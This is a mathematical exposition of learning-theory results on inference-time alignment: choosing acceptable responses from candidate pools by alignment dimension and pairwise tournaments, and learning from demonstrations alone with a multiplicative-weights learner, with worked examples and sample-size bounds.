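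We can also view the problem as learning which of two responses is better. Each reward function then gives a partial comparison function, which is undefined when both responses are good or both are bad. *A Theory of PAC Learnability of Partial Concept Classes* (Alon, Hanneke and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory of such functions and shows that finite VC dimension still determines which partial classes are learnable, although fitting a function to the data may not be enough to learn them. The alignment dimension is the VC dimension of the class of comparison functions.

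In one of their examples, each function equals 0 on half of n points and is undefined on the rest, and the data come only from points where the true function is defined. Always predicting 0 is correct and requires no data, but a learner that must output a function from the class has to guess where the true function is defined, which takes a number of examples proportional to n. Similarly, in the class with A and B, the comparison is always "A is better" or undefined. A selector can assume that A is better everywhere, without learning where B is also acceptable.

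### Why a binary reward is not enough

ERM is one case of a broader approach that Hanneke, Wang and Xu call learn-and-optimize. The system learns a reward function from the training data alone, then returns the candidate with the highest learned reward. The learned function need not belong to the reward class. Every method of this kind fails on their next example if its learned reward is binary and its tie-breaking rule adds no further information.

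Each prompt has 2p + 1 possible responses in a fixed order, y₁ to y₂ₚ₊₁, and a threshold s that varies arbitrarily between prompts. Responses up to yₛ are acceptable, and later ones are not. As with the length limits, the earlier of two responses is acceptable whenever the later one is, so the alignment dimension is 0 and a selector can return the earliest candidate.

In a construction that defeats learn-and-optimize, each prompt's threshold s is drawn independently and uniformly from 1 to 2p. The reference policy gives only two responses to each prompt, equally often: yₛ, the last acceptable response, and yₛ₊₁, the first unacceptable one. The training data contain no information about a new prompt's threshold, so the learned function's marks for that prompt's responses cannot depend on it.

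The table shows what happens with p = 2 if the learned function accepts the first two responses and rejects the other three. Each pool contains both responses that the reference policy gives, and ties are broken at random.

| Threshold | Acceptable candidate | Unacceptable candidate | Learned scores | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | y₁ | y₂ | 1 and 1 | 50% |
| 2 | y₂ | y₃ | 1 and 0 | 100% |
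| 3 | y₃ | y₄ | 0 and 0 | 50% |
| 4 | y₄ | y₅ | 0 and 0 | 50% |

The average is 62.5%. To see that no binary function does better, write r̂(yⱼ) for the learned score of yⱼ. When the threshold is s, the chance of success is

½ + ½ × (r̂(yₛ) − r̂(yₛ₊₁)).

Averaging over the 2p possible thresholds cancels all the scores except the first and the last, which leaves

½ + (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂ₚ₊₁)) / (4p).

This is at most ½ + 1/(4p). Hanneke, Wang and Xu state the error as at least ½, but this calculation gives at least ½ − 1/(4p). The difference does not affect their conclusion, because p can be as large as we like. With p = 100, no binary function succeeds more than 50.25% of the time.

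The condition on ties is essential. Without it, a function that accepts every response would succeed if the system broke ties in favour of the earliest one, but that success would be due entirely to the tie-breaking rule.

### Scores with more than two values

A real-valued score avoids the problem. If the score falls at every step from y₁ to y₂ₚ₊₁, the highest-scoring candidate is always the earliest one, and that candidate is acceptable whenever the pool contains an acceptable response. A binary score cannot do this because, after falling from 1 to 0, it has to rise before it can fall again. Even a few more values help. With ten values, a score can succeed up to about 90% of the time in this example when p is large.

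Hanneke, Wang and Xu note that their example does not rule out methods that learn a real-valued score, and they leave open whether such methods are enough in general. For classes of alignment dimension 0, a fixed score is always enough. If two possible acceptable sets for the same prompt each contained a response that the other lacked, the class would shatter that pair of responses. The possible acceptable sets are therefore nested, as in the threshold example, so responses can be ranked so that the top candidate is acceptable whenever any candidate is. Because responses are finite strings of tokens, some real-valued score reproduces this ranking. The open question concerns classes of dimension 1 or more, where a method may have to learn part of the ranking from data.

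*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies how to learn real-valued scores under different assumptions. The training set has numerical rewards for several responses to each prompt, and the model adds a term to the reward that depends only on the prompt, which might reflect the prompt's difficulty. This term doesn't affect which response is best, but it can cause errors in a method that fits the rewards directly. Fitting the differences between rewards for the same prompt cancels the term.

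For finite classes, their error bound for direct fitting includes a term for this distortion that does not shrink with more data. The bound for fitting differences has no such term. For linear classes, neither method is always better, because taking differences can make the estimates noisier. These results concern how to fit a score once the class is known to be finite or linear, and do not show which classes permit reliable selection.

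*Inference-time Alignment with Rewards in Besov Spaces* assumes the reward is a smooth function whose degree of smoothness can vary from region to region. It proves that neural-network reward models can then outperform linear models with fixed features. It also shows that alternating between generating responses and refitting the reward model reduces regret.

In practice, scoring candidates separately often works about as well as comparing them. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?*, fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model to choose among tools, web-page elements and other options. Some versions gave each candidate a real-valued score without using the others, and some took all the candidates as input together. On the three tests of tool and function selection, the best joint method beat the best separate method by less than three percentage points.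 On another test, of choosing among actions, separate scoring was right 62.6% of the time and the best joint method 41.6%, although part of this gap came from the format of the answers.

Scoring each response separately has a basic limit. Li and colleagues give the example of choosing the median of three numbers, where changing one candidate can reverse which of the other two is correct. No score that ignores the other candidates can always identify the median. The limit does not apply to acceptable sets, because whether a response is acceptable does not depend on the rest of the pool.

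### Accepting only what every consistent reward accepts

The selector can also use the new pool before choosing a reward function. It keeps every function in the class that agrees with the training labels and accepts at least one candidate in the pool. It then returns a candidate that all the remaining functions accept. Hanneke, Wang and Xu call this pessimism, but it differs from Huang and colleagues' inference-time pessimism, which penalizes moving away from the reference policy.

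This rule succeeds in the threshold example. Any function that accepts something in the pool must accept the earliest candidate, so the selector returns it. The rule also succeeds in the example with A and B. If both appear, every remaining function accepts A. If only B appears, the selector discards the functions that reject B and returns B.

In the paper's last example, a small change makes the rule fail. A is again acceptable on every prompt and B on an arbitrary subset, except on one prompt where B is certain to be acceptable and A may not be. The learner does not know which prompt this is. The VC dimension is still infinite, and the alignment dimension is 1. Any prompt could be the exception, so the class shatters a single triple, but no function makes B the only acceptable response on two prompts.

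Suppose a prompt is missing from the training data, the pool contains both A and B, and the exceptional prompt has not yet been identified. Some of the remaining functions treat this prompt as ordinary and accept only A, while others treat it as the exception and accept only B. No candidate is acceptable to all of them, so the selector has nothing to return.

With a million equally likely prompts, 1,000 training prompts, pools of 15 and a reference policy that gives A and B equally often, this happens on more than 99% of prompts. Always returning A when it appears would fail on at most one prompt in a million, apart from pools with no acceptable response. The pessimistic rule fails because it rules out A if even one function accepts only B, however unlikely it is that the new prompt is the exception.

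A simple method learns this class with little data. It returns A if A is in the pool, unless the training data showed that A is unacceptable on this prompt, in which case it returns B. When the pool contains an acceptable response, the method can make a mistake only if the prompt is the exceptional one, the pool includes A, and no training pool for that prompt included A. If such pools make up more than a share ε of all pools, a training set of m pools contains none of them with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. If they are rarer, mistakes on them affect at most a share ε of prompts. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, 93 labelled pools are enough, the same number as for the length limit.

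Balcan and colleagues use a similar intersection rule to verify solutions. Their verifier accepts a solution only if every verifier consistent with the training data accepts it, so it never accepts a faulty one. It may reject some correct solutions, but rarely when it has enough training data. It can also reject every solution it sees, whereas a selector has to return one of its candidates. They can bound the amount of data needed in terms of the VC dimension if the class of verifiers is closed under intersection, meaning that the rule of accepting only what two verifiers in the class both accept is also in the class. The class with one exceptional prompt is not closed under intersection, because no response satisfies both a rule that accepts only A and a rule that accepts only B.

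## The pairwise tournament

To prove that a finite alignment dimension is enough, Hanneke, Wang and Xu use a method that compares responses only in pairs. It learns a comparator, which takes a prompt and two responses and picks one of the responses. For a new prompt, the method runs the comparator on every pair of candidates in the pool and returns a candidate with the most wins.

The comparator only has to be right on mixed pairs, in which exactly one response is acceptable. If both responses are acceptable or both are unacceptable, neither choice counts as a mistake.

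### Learning to compare

Training starts by taking one random pair of candidates from each of the m labelled pools. If the two candidates have the same label, the method discards the pair. Otherwise the labels show which response should win, and the pair becomes a training example. If 20% of the reference policy's responses are acceptable, only 32% of random pairs have different labels, and the method discards the rest.

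Using a single pair per pool wastes labels but keeps the training examples independent. Two pairs from the same pool would share a prompt and perhaps a response, and the guarantee for the comparator assumes independent examples.

The possible comparison functions are undefined on pairs with equal labels, so they form what Alon and colleagues call a partial concept class. One of their examples is the class of linear classifiers with a margin, which separate two groups of points with a flat boundary and are undefined within a certain distance of it. The VC dimension of ordinary linear classifiers grows with the number of coordinates, but the VC dimension of this class has an upper limit that depends only on the margin.

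Giving every tied pair a winner so that ordinary learning theory applies can make an easy class unlearnable. In the earlier class where A is always acceptable and B only sometimes, letting A win every tie works. But if B wins every tie, the winner can vary arbitrarily from prompt to prompt, and the VC dimension is infinite. Alon and colleagues even construct a partial class of VC dimension 1 for which every way of filling in the undefined values gives infinite VC dimension.

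### The one-inclusion graph

The comparator relies on a prediction method that David Haussler, Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced in the 1980s. The method builds a one-inclusion graph from n training pairs and one new pair. Each vertex is one way the class could label all n + 1 pairs, and an edge joins any two labellings that differ on exactly one pair.

The training labels rule out all but one or two of these labellings. If one remains, it determines the prediction. If two remain, they differ only on the new pair, so an edge joins them. The algorithm gives every edge a direction before using the labels, and it predicts the new pair's label from the labelling the edge points to.

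The algorithm is wrong about a pair only if that pair's edge points away from the true labelling. When the VC dimension is d, we can direct the edges so that at most d of them point away from any given labelling. Each of the n + 1 pairs is equally likely to be the new one, so the expected error is at most d/(n + 1).

In one example class, A is acceptable on every prompt except possibly one, where B is certain to be acceptable. Across n + 1 mixed pairs from different prompts, A wins either all of them or all but one. The graph is therefore a star whose centre is the labelling in which A always wins. If every edge points to the centre, at most one edge points away from any labelling. The algorithm then chooses A on every prompt it has not seen.

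An algorithm can have a low average error and still do very badly on some training sets. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) show this with star graphs like the one above in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*. Their inputs come from 2n equally likely points, and the training set contains n different ones. They direct the edges so that the guarantee on average error holds up to a constant factor, but at least one training set in every 2n + 1 gives a predictor that is wrong half the time.

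Hanneke, Wang and Xu therefore use Alon and colleagues' learner, which combines many one-inclusion predictors. Combining them makes a large error unlikely but adds a squared logarithm to the number of examples. Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal PAC Bounds Without Uniform Convergence*, avoid the extra factor by combining predictors trained on longer and longer initial parts of the data. For a partial class of VC dimension d, the error is then at most

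9.64 × (d + ln(2/δ)) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. This matches the best possible rate up to a constant.

### Counting wins

Suppose a pool has at least one acceptable candidate and B unacceptable ones, and the comparator always picks an acceptable candidate over an unacceptable one. Each acceptable candidate beats all B unacceptable ones, so it has at least B wins. Each unacceptable candidate can beat only other unacceptable ones, so it has at most B − 1 wins. The candidate with the most wins is therefore acceptable.

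For example, in a pool of 19 with four acceptable candidates, each acceptable candidate wins at least 15 comparisons and each unacceptable one wins at most 14. Comparisons between two acceptable candidates, or between two unacceptable ones, can go either way and can even form cycles.

The tournament can also survive some mistakes. Let E be the number of mixed pairs that the comparator gets wrong. On average, an acceptable candidate wins (G − 1)/2 comparisons with other acceptable candidates and B − E/G with unacceptable ones. An unacceptable candidate wins at most B − 1 + E in total, so it can finish first or tie for first only if

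B − 1 + E ≥ B − E/G + (G − 1)/2,

which simplifies to E ≥ G/2. With four acceptable candidates, one mistake cannot change the outcome.

### How many candidates and how much training

The method can fail because the pool has no acceptable candidate or because the comparator gets a mixed pair wrong. Hanneke, Wang and Xu allow each of these a probability of ε/2. The first condition is

N ≥ (1/γ) ln(2/ε).

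For the second, let η be the probability that a random pair is mixed and the comparator gets it wrong. A pool has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the chance of any mistake on a mixed pair is at most N(N − 1)/2 × η. To keep this below ε/2, the method needs

η ≤ ε / (N(N − 1)).

With γ = 0.2 and ε = 0.05, the first condition gives 5 × ln 40 ≈ 18.4, so N = 19. There are 171 comparisons, and the permitted error per random pair is 0.05/342, or about 0.00015.

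The method works even when mixed pairs are rare. If they make up less than a fraction η of random pairs, even a comparator that gets every mixed pair wrong would meet the target. If they are more common, the training data contain enough of them to learn from.

Since the number of training examples grows in proportion to 1/η, the number of labelled pools required is of order

N² × (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

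ignoring logarithms, where d is the alignment dimension. A selector with a larger pool than it needs can ignore the extra candidates, so the N that matters is the smallest adequate one. Halving γ roughly doubles this N and so roughly quadruples the training data.

Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave the constant unspecified. For a sense of scale, Aden-Ali and colleagues' 2023 bound requires about 415,000 labelled pools when d = 1, δ = 0.01 and the other values are as above. The class with one exceptional prompt also has d = 1, but the simple rule for that class needed only 93 pools. When d = 0, each pair has at most one possible winner, and the comparator needs no training.

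### The lower bound

The other half of the theorem is that no method can learn a class of infinite alignment dimension. The proof takes d triples that the class shatters, each consisting of a prompt and two responses. The prompt comes from a triple chosen at random. The reference policy then picks a random triple with that prompt and flips a coin to choose one of its two responses. The true reward accepts exactly one response in each triple, also chosen by a coin flip, so γ is ½.

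The m training pools contain mN responses, which reveal the acceptable response in at most mN triples. Each of the N candidates in a new pool comes from one of these triples with probability at most mN/d on average, so with probability at least 1 − mN²/d, no candidate comes from any of them. The training data then contain no information about any candidate, and the method returns an unacceptable response with probability 1/2.

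If m is at most d/(4N²), this happens at least three quarters of the time, and the average error is at least 3/8. For some fixed reward function in the class, the error is then at least 1/8 on at least two sevenths of training sets. If the alignment dimension is infinite, then for any finite m and N we can choose d large enough for this bound to hold.

For a finite dimension, the two bounds are far apart. The upper bound grows with dN², while the lower bound excludes only values of m up to d/(4N²). With N = 19, the lower bound excludes nothing until d reaches 1,444. At d = 1,000,000, it excludes training sets of up to 692 pools, while the upper bound, with the same constant as before, is about 66 billion pools.

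Some of this gap reflects real differences between classes with the same alignment dimension. Suppose a million shattered triples all share one prompt, and the reference policy is the one in the proof. The selector only has to identify one acceptable response among the 19 candidates, and about 18,000 training pools are enough to keep the error below 5%. If each triple has its own prompt instead, a method can only guess on prompts missing from the training data, and it needs about 2.3 million pools to reach the same error. The alignment dimension therefore determines whether a class is learnable, but not how much data it takes. Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave the best dependence on γ, ε and δ open.

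### Cheaper tournaments

The proof does not require comparing every pair. In a knockout tournament, candidates meet in pairs and only the winners continue. If the comparator is right on every mixed pair, an acceptable candidate can lose only to another acceptable one, so the winner is acceptable whenever the pool contains an acceptable candidate. A pool of 19 then takes 18 comparisons instead of 171, but one mistake in the final can make the tournament return an unacceptable response.

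Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models*, analyse knockouts in which a language model does the comparing, with no training on labelled pools. They assume that the model picks the correct solution in any mixed pair with probability at least p, for some p above ½. Each match repeats the comparison K times and takes the majority. The chance of failure is at most

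(1 − γ)^N + ⌈log₂ N⌉ × e^(−2K(p − ½)²).

With p = 0.7 and the same γ and ε, 19 candidates and 67 repetitions are enough, for a total of 1,206 comparisons. Repeating a comparison does not help if a learned comparator gives the same answer every time. A language model can also be consistently wrong about a particular pair, which breaks the assumption. Chen and colleagues therefore propose a league as well, which ranks candidates by their average results against random opponents. A league can still work despite consistent mistakes on some pairs if some correct solutions have a higher average win rate than every incorrect one.

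Hanneke, Wang and Xu report no experiments, but tournaments with other comparators have done well in practice. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares knockout and all-pairs tournaments for choosing among written proofs. Both select proofs that are clearly better than the average candidate. The all-pairs version might have kept improving beyond 16 candidates, but with 16 it already needs 120 comparisons, while the knockout needs 15.

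Guan and Du (2026), in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, ran knockout tournaments among eight candidates on competition mathematics, hard multiple-choice questions and chess. Several prompted language models judged each match, each on one aspect, such as logical soundness. Such judges tend to favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so Guan and Du ran every comparison in both orders and picked at random when the two answers disagreed. In 14 of 15 combinations of task and generating model, their method did better than voting, a reward model, and judges that approved or rejected each candidate separately. This result supports comparing candidates with each other, but the study did not test whether a comparator learned from labelled pools can be accurate enough for the theorem.

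### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the true reward is in the reward class, and the tournament makes this assumption hard to relax. Alon and colleagues show that partial classes of finite VC dimension are also learnable in the agnostic case, but the resulting comparator is only about as accurate as the best one in the class. If that comparator gets 1% of random pairs wrong, a pool of 19 averages 1.7 mistakes, and the bound on the chance of failure is above 1.

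The formal setting also makes each training pool as large as the test pool. Hanneke, Wang and Xu explain that the one-inclusion graph needs training and test examples to come from the same distribution. But their proof applies the graph to pairs and uses only one pair from each training pool, so two labelled responses per prompt would give the same guarantee. In the example with d = 1, that would reduce the number of labels from about 7.9 million to 830,000.

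Computation is another obstacle. Alon and colleagues' learner returns to the training data for every new pair because it never produces a finished comparator. The graph has a vertex for every labelling that the class permits, which can be far too many to list. *Is Efficient PAC Learning Possible with an Oracle* (Daskalakis and Golowich, 2024) gives the first learner for partial classes that avoids building the graph. It only needs a way to check whether some function in the class fits a given set of labels. To direct an edge, it runs random walks from both ends and points the edge away from the end whose walks tend to leave the graph sooner.

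The number of such questions grows only polynomially, but the number of training examples grows with d³ instead of d. The method is fast only if each question can be answered quickly. For a large neural network, even deciding whether some setting of the weights fits the labels can be hard.

### Three open questions

Hanneke, Wang and Xu ask which classes are learnable when each training prompt has only one labelled response. They conjecture that the alignment dimension still determines which are learnable, since having one label instead of two should make little difference when rewards are binary. Their proof does not extend to this case, because a single response never forms a mixed pair.

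They also ask when a learner can produce an acceptable response without a pool, which is a different problem from selection. In the earlier example, each acceptable set is {1, 2} or {1, 3}, so a learner that writes its own answers can always answer 1. But a selector cannot succeed if the reference policy gives only 2 and 3, and the alignment dimension in this example is infinite. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues study prediction without a pool for prompts with at most ℓ acceptable answers. Hanneke, Wang and Xu prefer selection as a model of practice because a response from the reference policy keeps that policy's fluency and broad knowledge.

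The third question is how to learn from preferences when rewards are graded. Each training example would have two responses and a label showing which is better, and the learner would aim to produce a response that beats a fresh one from the reference policy with probability at least 1 − ε. The counting argument still works, since a perfect comparator would make the best candidate win. But the best of N candidates beats a fresh response with probability N/(N + 1), because each of the N + 1 responses is equally likely to be the best. An ε of 0.001 therefore requires 999 candidates, compared with 39 for binary rewards with γ = 0.2. Hanneke, Wang and Xu also do not know how to describe the reference policy's quality here with a single number like γ.

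Real preferences may not follow any ranking. If most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each response wins one comparison and the tournament has no clear winner. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) handles such cycles by treating the choice as a game between two players, each trying to pick the candidate that people will prefer. The method computes the game's equilibrium, a set of probabilities over the candidates that no opponent can beat more than half the time, and uses those probabilities to draw the response. If the cycle is symmetrical, it returns A, B and C equally often.

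Hosseini and colleagues take the preference model as given, with a root-mean-square error of ε_P on pairs from the reference policy. They prove that the strongest opponent beats their method with probability at most 0.5 + 1.5 × ε_P × C_max, where C_max is the largest coverage coefficient that any policy can have. No method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case. C_max equals 1 divided by the probability of the reference policy's rarest response, so it is 3 for three equally likely answers. For free text, it is so large that the bound guarantees nothing.

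## Learning only from examples of correct answers

The pairwise tournament learns by comparing good responses with bad ones, so it cannot learn from demonstrations alone, which contain only good responses. Joshi and colleagues (October 2025; ICLR 2026) show that a learner given only demonstrations can still find an acceptable answer to a new prompt.

In the basic setting, the learner receives m prompts drawn independently from a fixed distribution, each with one acceptable response from a demonstrator. The demonstrator may be a person or another model, and may favour some acceptable responses over others in any way. The learner receives no rewards and no feedback on whether its own answers are acceptable. Its only other information is a finite reward class 𝓡 that contains the true reward.

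This method learns a policy that produces its own answer to a new prompt, choosing from all possible responses rather than from a pool. It needs no reference policy, so its guarantee does not depend on γ.

A demonstration carries less information than a labelled pool, but it can be enough because the learner needs only one acceptable answer. The learner can often find one without knowing which others are acceptable.

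### Small reward classes and small demonstrator classes

Joshi and colleagues compare two assumptions about where the demonstrations come from. Under the demonstrator-class assumption, the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known class Π, and the reward can be anything. The reward-class assumption restricts only the true reward, which must belong to the class 𝓡. For mathematics problems, the first requires a model of how particular students write their solutions, while the second requires only a model of what makes a solution correct.

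The two are easiest to compare when the demonstrator is optimal, which for binary rewards means that it always gives an acceptable response if one exists. Many different demonstrators can be optimal for the same reward. Suppose 100 prompts each have ten acceptable responses, and for each prompt the demonstrator picks uniformly at random from a fixed, non-empty subset of them. Each prompt has 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 such subsets, so there are 1,023¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, possible demonstrators. If the probabilities can be unequal, there are infinitely many.

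The amount of data needed grows with the logarithm of the class size. For a class of size 1,023¹⁰⁰, the natural logarithm is about 693, and it doubles if the number of prompts doubles. A learner that has to identify the demonstrator would therefore need more data for every additional prompt, even though there is only one possible reward.

Conversely, a small demonstrator class always gives a small reward class. Each demonstrator in Π defines a binary reward that accepts exactly the responses that demonstrator might give, so there are at most |Π| such rewards. The true reward may not be among them, but if the actual demonstrator is optimal, the true reward accepts every response the demonstrator might give. A learner therefore does at least as well on the true reward as on the one defined by the actual demonstrator.

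Any method that can learn from optimal demonstrations with a small reward class can therefore also learn with a small demonstrator class, from the same number of examples. The reverse is false, so the reward-class assumption is strictly weaker. This argument requires an optimal demonstrator. If a demonstrator gives a wrong answer 1% of the time, that answer also earns the artificial reward, and a learner could earn full artificial reward by always giving it.

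### Two ways maximum likelihood can fail

Supervised fine-tuning usually relies on maximum likelihood, which chooses the policy that gives the training responses the highest probability. This works well when the demonstrator belongs to a small class. With an optimal demonstrator, the error is at most

6 × ln(2|Π|/δ) / m

with probability at least 1 − δ. For a million possible demonstrators, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, about 2,300 examples are enough. Maximum likelihood succeeds here by cloning, which means reproducing the demonstrator's own distribution over responses.

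Even with a small reward class, we still have to choose the set of policies that maximum likelihood searches over. One option is to include every policy that always answers acceptably under some reward in 𝓡. Suppose there are two responses, A and B, and two candidate rewards. On every prompt, the first reward accepts only A and the second accepts both. The first is the true reward, so every demonstration is A.

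One policy answers A on every training prompt and B on every other prompt. Its answers are always acceptable under the second reward, so it belongs to the class. It also gives every training response a probability of 1, so no policy assigns the training data a higher likelihood. With 1,000 demonstrations from 100,000 equally likely prompts, it is right at most 1% of the time.

The policy that always answers A is always right, but both policies have the same likelihood because likelihood depends only on a policy's behaviour on the training prompts.

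The other option is a smaller class, with one policy for each reward. The natural choice is the policy that picks evenly among the responses that the reward accepts. This can also fail, because the demonstrator may not pick evenly. Suppose there is one prompt with eight possible responses:

- Reward 1 accepts y*, a₁, a₂ and a₃.
- Reward 2 accepts y*, b₁, b₂, b₃ and b₄.

Reward 2 is the true one, and the demonstrator always answers y*. The policy for reward 1 gives y* a probability of 1/4, and the policy for reward 2 gives it 1/5. Maximum likelihood therefore picks the policy for reward 1, which gives an unacceptable response three quarters of the time. More data strengthens the wrong choice, since the likelihood of the wrong policy is about nine times that of the right one after ten examples and about five billion times after 100. With larger sets of acceptable responses built the same way,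 the success rate can be as close to zero as we like. The learner could have succeeded every time by answering y*, which both rewards accept.

These two constructions show that a small reward class is not enough by itself to guarantee that maximum likelihood succeeds. They do not realistically describe fine-tuning. A large network trained on many copies of y* would learn to answer y*, and one trained only on A would be unlikely to switch to B on new prompts.

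The smaller class does come with a weaker guarantee. Let ℓ be the largest number of responses that any reward in the class accepts on a prompt. With on the order of (log |𝓡| + log(1/δ))/ε examples, the maximum-likelihood policy gives at least one acceptable response probability at least 1/ℓ on all but a fraction ε of prompts. Where this holds, the policy could serve as a reference policy with γ of at least 1/ℓ. For essays, though, ℓ grows exponentially with length, so the guarantee is of little use.

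### Why a majority of the consistent rewards is not enough

A more direct approach is to discard every reward under which a demonstration is unacceptable, then answer with a response that is acceptable under all the remaining rewards. This resembles the pessimistic rule in the selection problem, which failed when no candidate was acceptable under every remaining reward. Joshi and colleagues first analyse a version that avoids this failure by choosing the response that is acceptable under the most remaining rewards.

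In the online setting, prompts arrive one at a time, and the learner answers each one before receiving a demonstration. The majority rule chooses a response acceptable to all the remaining rewards whenever one exists. If it makes a mistake, no such response existed, so the demonstration is unacceptable to at least one remaining reward, which is then eliminated. The rule therefore makes at most |𝓡| − 1 mistakes.

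In ordinary classification, the same rule makes at most log₂ |𝓡| mistakes. Each function accepts only one label, so a mistake rules out every function that accepted the wrong label, which is at least half of those remaining if that label had a majority. When several answers can be acceptable, many rewards may accept both the wrong answer and the demonstration, so none of these are ruled out.

An example with four rewards shows the problem. The true reward accepts only B on each of three prompts. Each of the three false rewards accepts only A on a different prompt and accepts both answers on the other two. On the first prompt, three rewards accept A and three accept B. If the rule breaks ties in favor of A, it makes a mistake, and the demonstration of B eliminates only the reward that rejects B on that prompt. The next two prompts are tied in the same way, so the rule makes three mistakes.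 With two such false rewards per prompt, more of the remaining rewards accept A than B each time, so the rule fails even without ties. With about a million rewards, it can make about 500,000 mistakes.

### The multiplicative-weights learner

Joshi and colleagues solve this by giving each reward a weight. For binary rewards and correct demonstrations, the learner works as follows:

1. Give every reward in 𝓡 a weight of 1.
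2. When a prompt arrives, add up the weights of the rewards that accept each possible response, and answer with the response that has the highest total.
3. After seeing the demonstration, set the weight of every reward that rejects it to 0.
4. Double the weight of every reward that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's own answer.
5. Leave the other weights unchanged and move on to the next prompt.

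The learner can carry out step 4 without knowing whether its answer was right. For each candidate reward, it checks whether its answer would have been a mistake if that reward were the true one. It then doubles the weight of every surviving reward for which the answer would have been a mistake. The true reward's weight therefore doubles every time the learner makes a mistake.

In the last example, the true reward's weight rises to 2 after the first mistake. On the second prompt, B has a total of 3 and A has 2, so the learner answers correctly. It also gets the third prompt right, so it makes one mistake instead of three.

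In another example, the learner's answer and the demonstration are different but both acceptable. The class again has four rewards, and r₁ is the true one. The table lists the answers that each reward accepts.

| Reward | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ (true) | B | A, B | B |
| r₂ | A | A | A |
| r₃ | A, B | B | A |
| r₄ | A, B | A | A |

The demonstrator answers B every time, and ties again go to A.

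| Prompt | Total for A | Total for B | Learner's answer | New weights of r₁, r₂, r₃, r₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | A, unacceptable | 2, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | A, acceptable | 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | A, unacceptable | 4, 0, 0, 0 |

On the first prompt, the demonstration rules out r₂. The weight of r₁ doubles because r₁ accepts B but not A, while r₃ and r₄ accept both and keep their weights. On the second prompt, the learner's answer is acceptable, but the demonstration does not show this, so the learner doubles the weight of r₃, a false reward under which A would have been a mistake. This contributes to the mistake on the third prompt, where r₁ and r₃ tie. The learner then doubles the weight of r₁ to 4 and eliminates r₃.

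### Why the number of mistakes is logarithmic

The total weight in the example stays at 4 throughout. In general, it can fall but never rise. The learner doubles the weight on rewards that accept the demonstration but reject its answer, and removes all the weight on rewards that accept its answer but reject the demonstration. It removes at least as much weight as it adds, because it chose the response whose accepting rewards had the highest total weight, and the demonstration was one of the options.

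The total starts at |𝓡|, so no single reward can ever have a weight above |𝓡|. After M mistakes, the true reward has a weight of 2^M, because the demonstrations never eliminate it. Therefore 2^M ≤ |𝓡|, and

M ≤ log₂ |𝓡|.

With four rewards, the limit is two mistakes, which the example reaches. With a million rewards, it is 19.

The proof requires the learner's answer to have at least as much weight as the demonstration. If the learner had to choose from a pool, every candidate might have less weight than the demonstration, and the total weight could then rise. The mistake bound therefore does not apply to selection from a pool without further assumptions.

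The learner also does not need to work out which reward is true. In the example where one reward accepts only A and another accepts both A and B, the weighted learner answers A, which both rewards accept. Inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to recover the reward from an expert's behaviour, cannot identify the true reward here because demonstrations of A are consistent with both.

### From a mistake bound to a guarantee on new prompts

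To get a policy for new prompts, Joshi and colleagues run the learner once through the m examples and record the answering rule it used at each step. For a new prompt, the policy picks one of these m rules at random and gives that rule's answer. Each training prompt was new to the rule that answered it, so the rules' mistake rate in training is a fair estimate of their error rate on new prompts. With a million rewards, the rules make at most 19 mistakes in total, so after 400 examples the policy's expected error is at most 19/400, or 4.75%.

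For a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − δ, they use a version with gentler weight changes and prove that the error is at most

(16 × log₂ |𝓡| + 12 × log₂(2/δ)) / m.

With a million rewards, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, this requires about 8,200 demonstrations. The bound for fitting a finite reward class to labelled pools gave 369 pools for the same values, but the two bounds differ only in their constants. So for finite classes, having only positive examples increases these bounds by at most a constant factor if the learner can produce its own answers.

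The error does not depend on the number of acceptable answers or possible responses. The demonstrator can choose among optimal answers in any way, even based on earlier prompts and answers, as long as the prompts are independent.

The resulting policy is random, and there may be no single reward in 𝓡 under which all its answers are acceptable. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether a deterministic policy, or one whose answers are all acceptable under some single reward in 𝓡, can achieve the same logarithmic rate. The rule that looks for an answer acceptable under every remaining reward can meet both conditions, but the number of examples it needs grows at least linearly with |𝓡|.

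### When demonstrators make mistakes

If a demonstration can be wrong, setting weights to zero is dangerous, because one bad example could eliminate the true reward. The general version of the learner changes weights by smaller factors and also allows rewards anywhere between 0 and 1. For a given reward, call the shortfall of a response the highest reward available on that prompt minus the reward of the response. With a step size τ, the learner multiplies each reward's weight by

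(1 + τ)^(shortfall of its own answer) × (1 − τ)^(shortfall of the demonstration).

It computes both shortfalls separately under each candidate reward. With binary rewards, correct demonstrations and τ = 1, this is the original rule. The total weight again never rises, and for τ up to ½ the learner's total shortfall under the true reward is at most

(1 + 2τ) × the demonstrator's total shortfall + log₂ |𝓡| / τ.

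Suppose there are a million rewards, and the demonstrator is wrong on 100 of 1,000 prompts that all have an acceptable answer. The best τ is about 0.32, and the learner makes at most 226 mistakes. If the demonstrator is instead wrong on 10,000 of 100,000 such prompts, the learner makes at most about 11,300 mistakes with a smaller τ. The bound on the learner's error rate falls from 22.6% to 11.3%, close to the demonstrator's 10%.

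On new prompts, the learned policy's average reward falls below the demonstrator's by an amount of order

√(D × log(|𝓡|/δ) / m) + log(|𝓡|/δ) / m,

where D is an upper bound on the demonstrator's average shortfall. The first term disappears when the demonstrator is optimal. Otherwise it eventually dominates, and the gap shrinks as 1/√m instead of 1/m. A designer who knows nothing about the demonstrator can set D = 1, which is always valid but gives only the slower rate.

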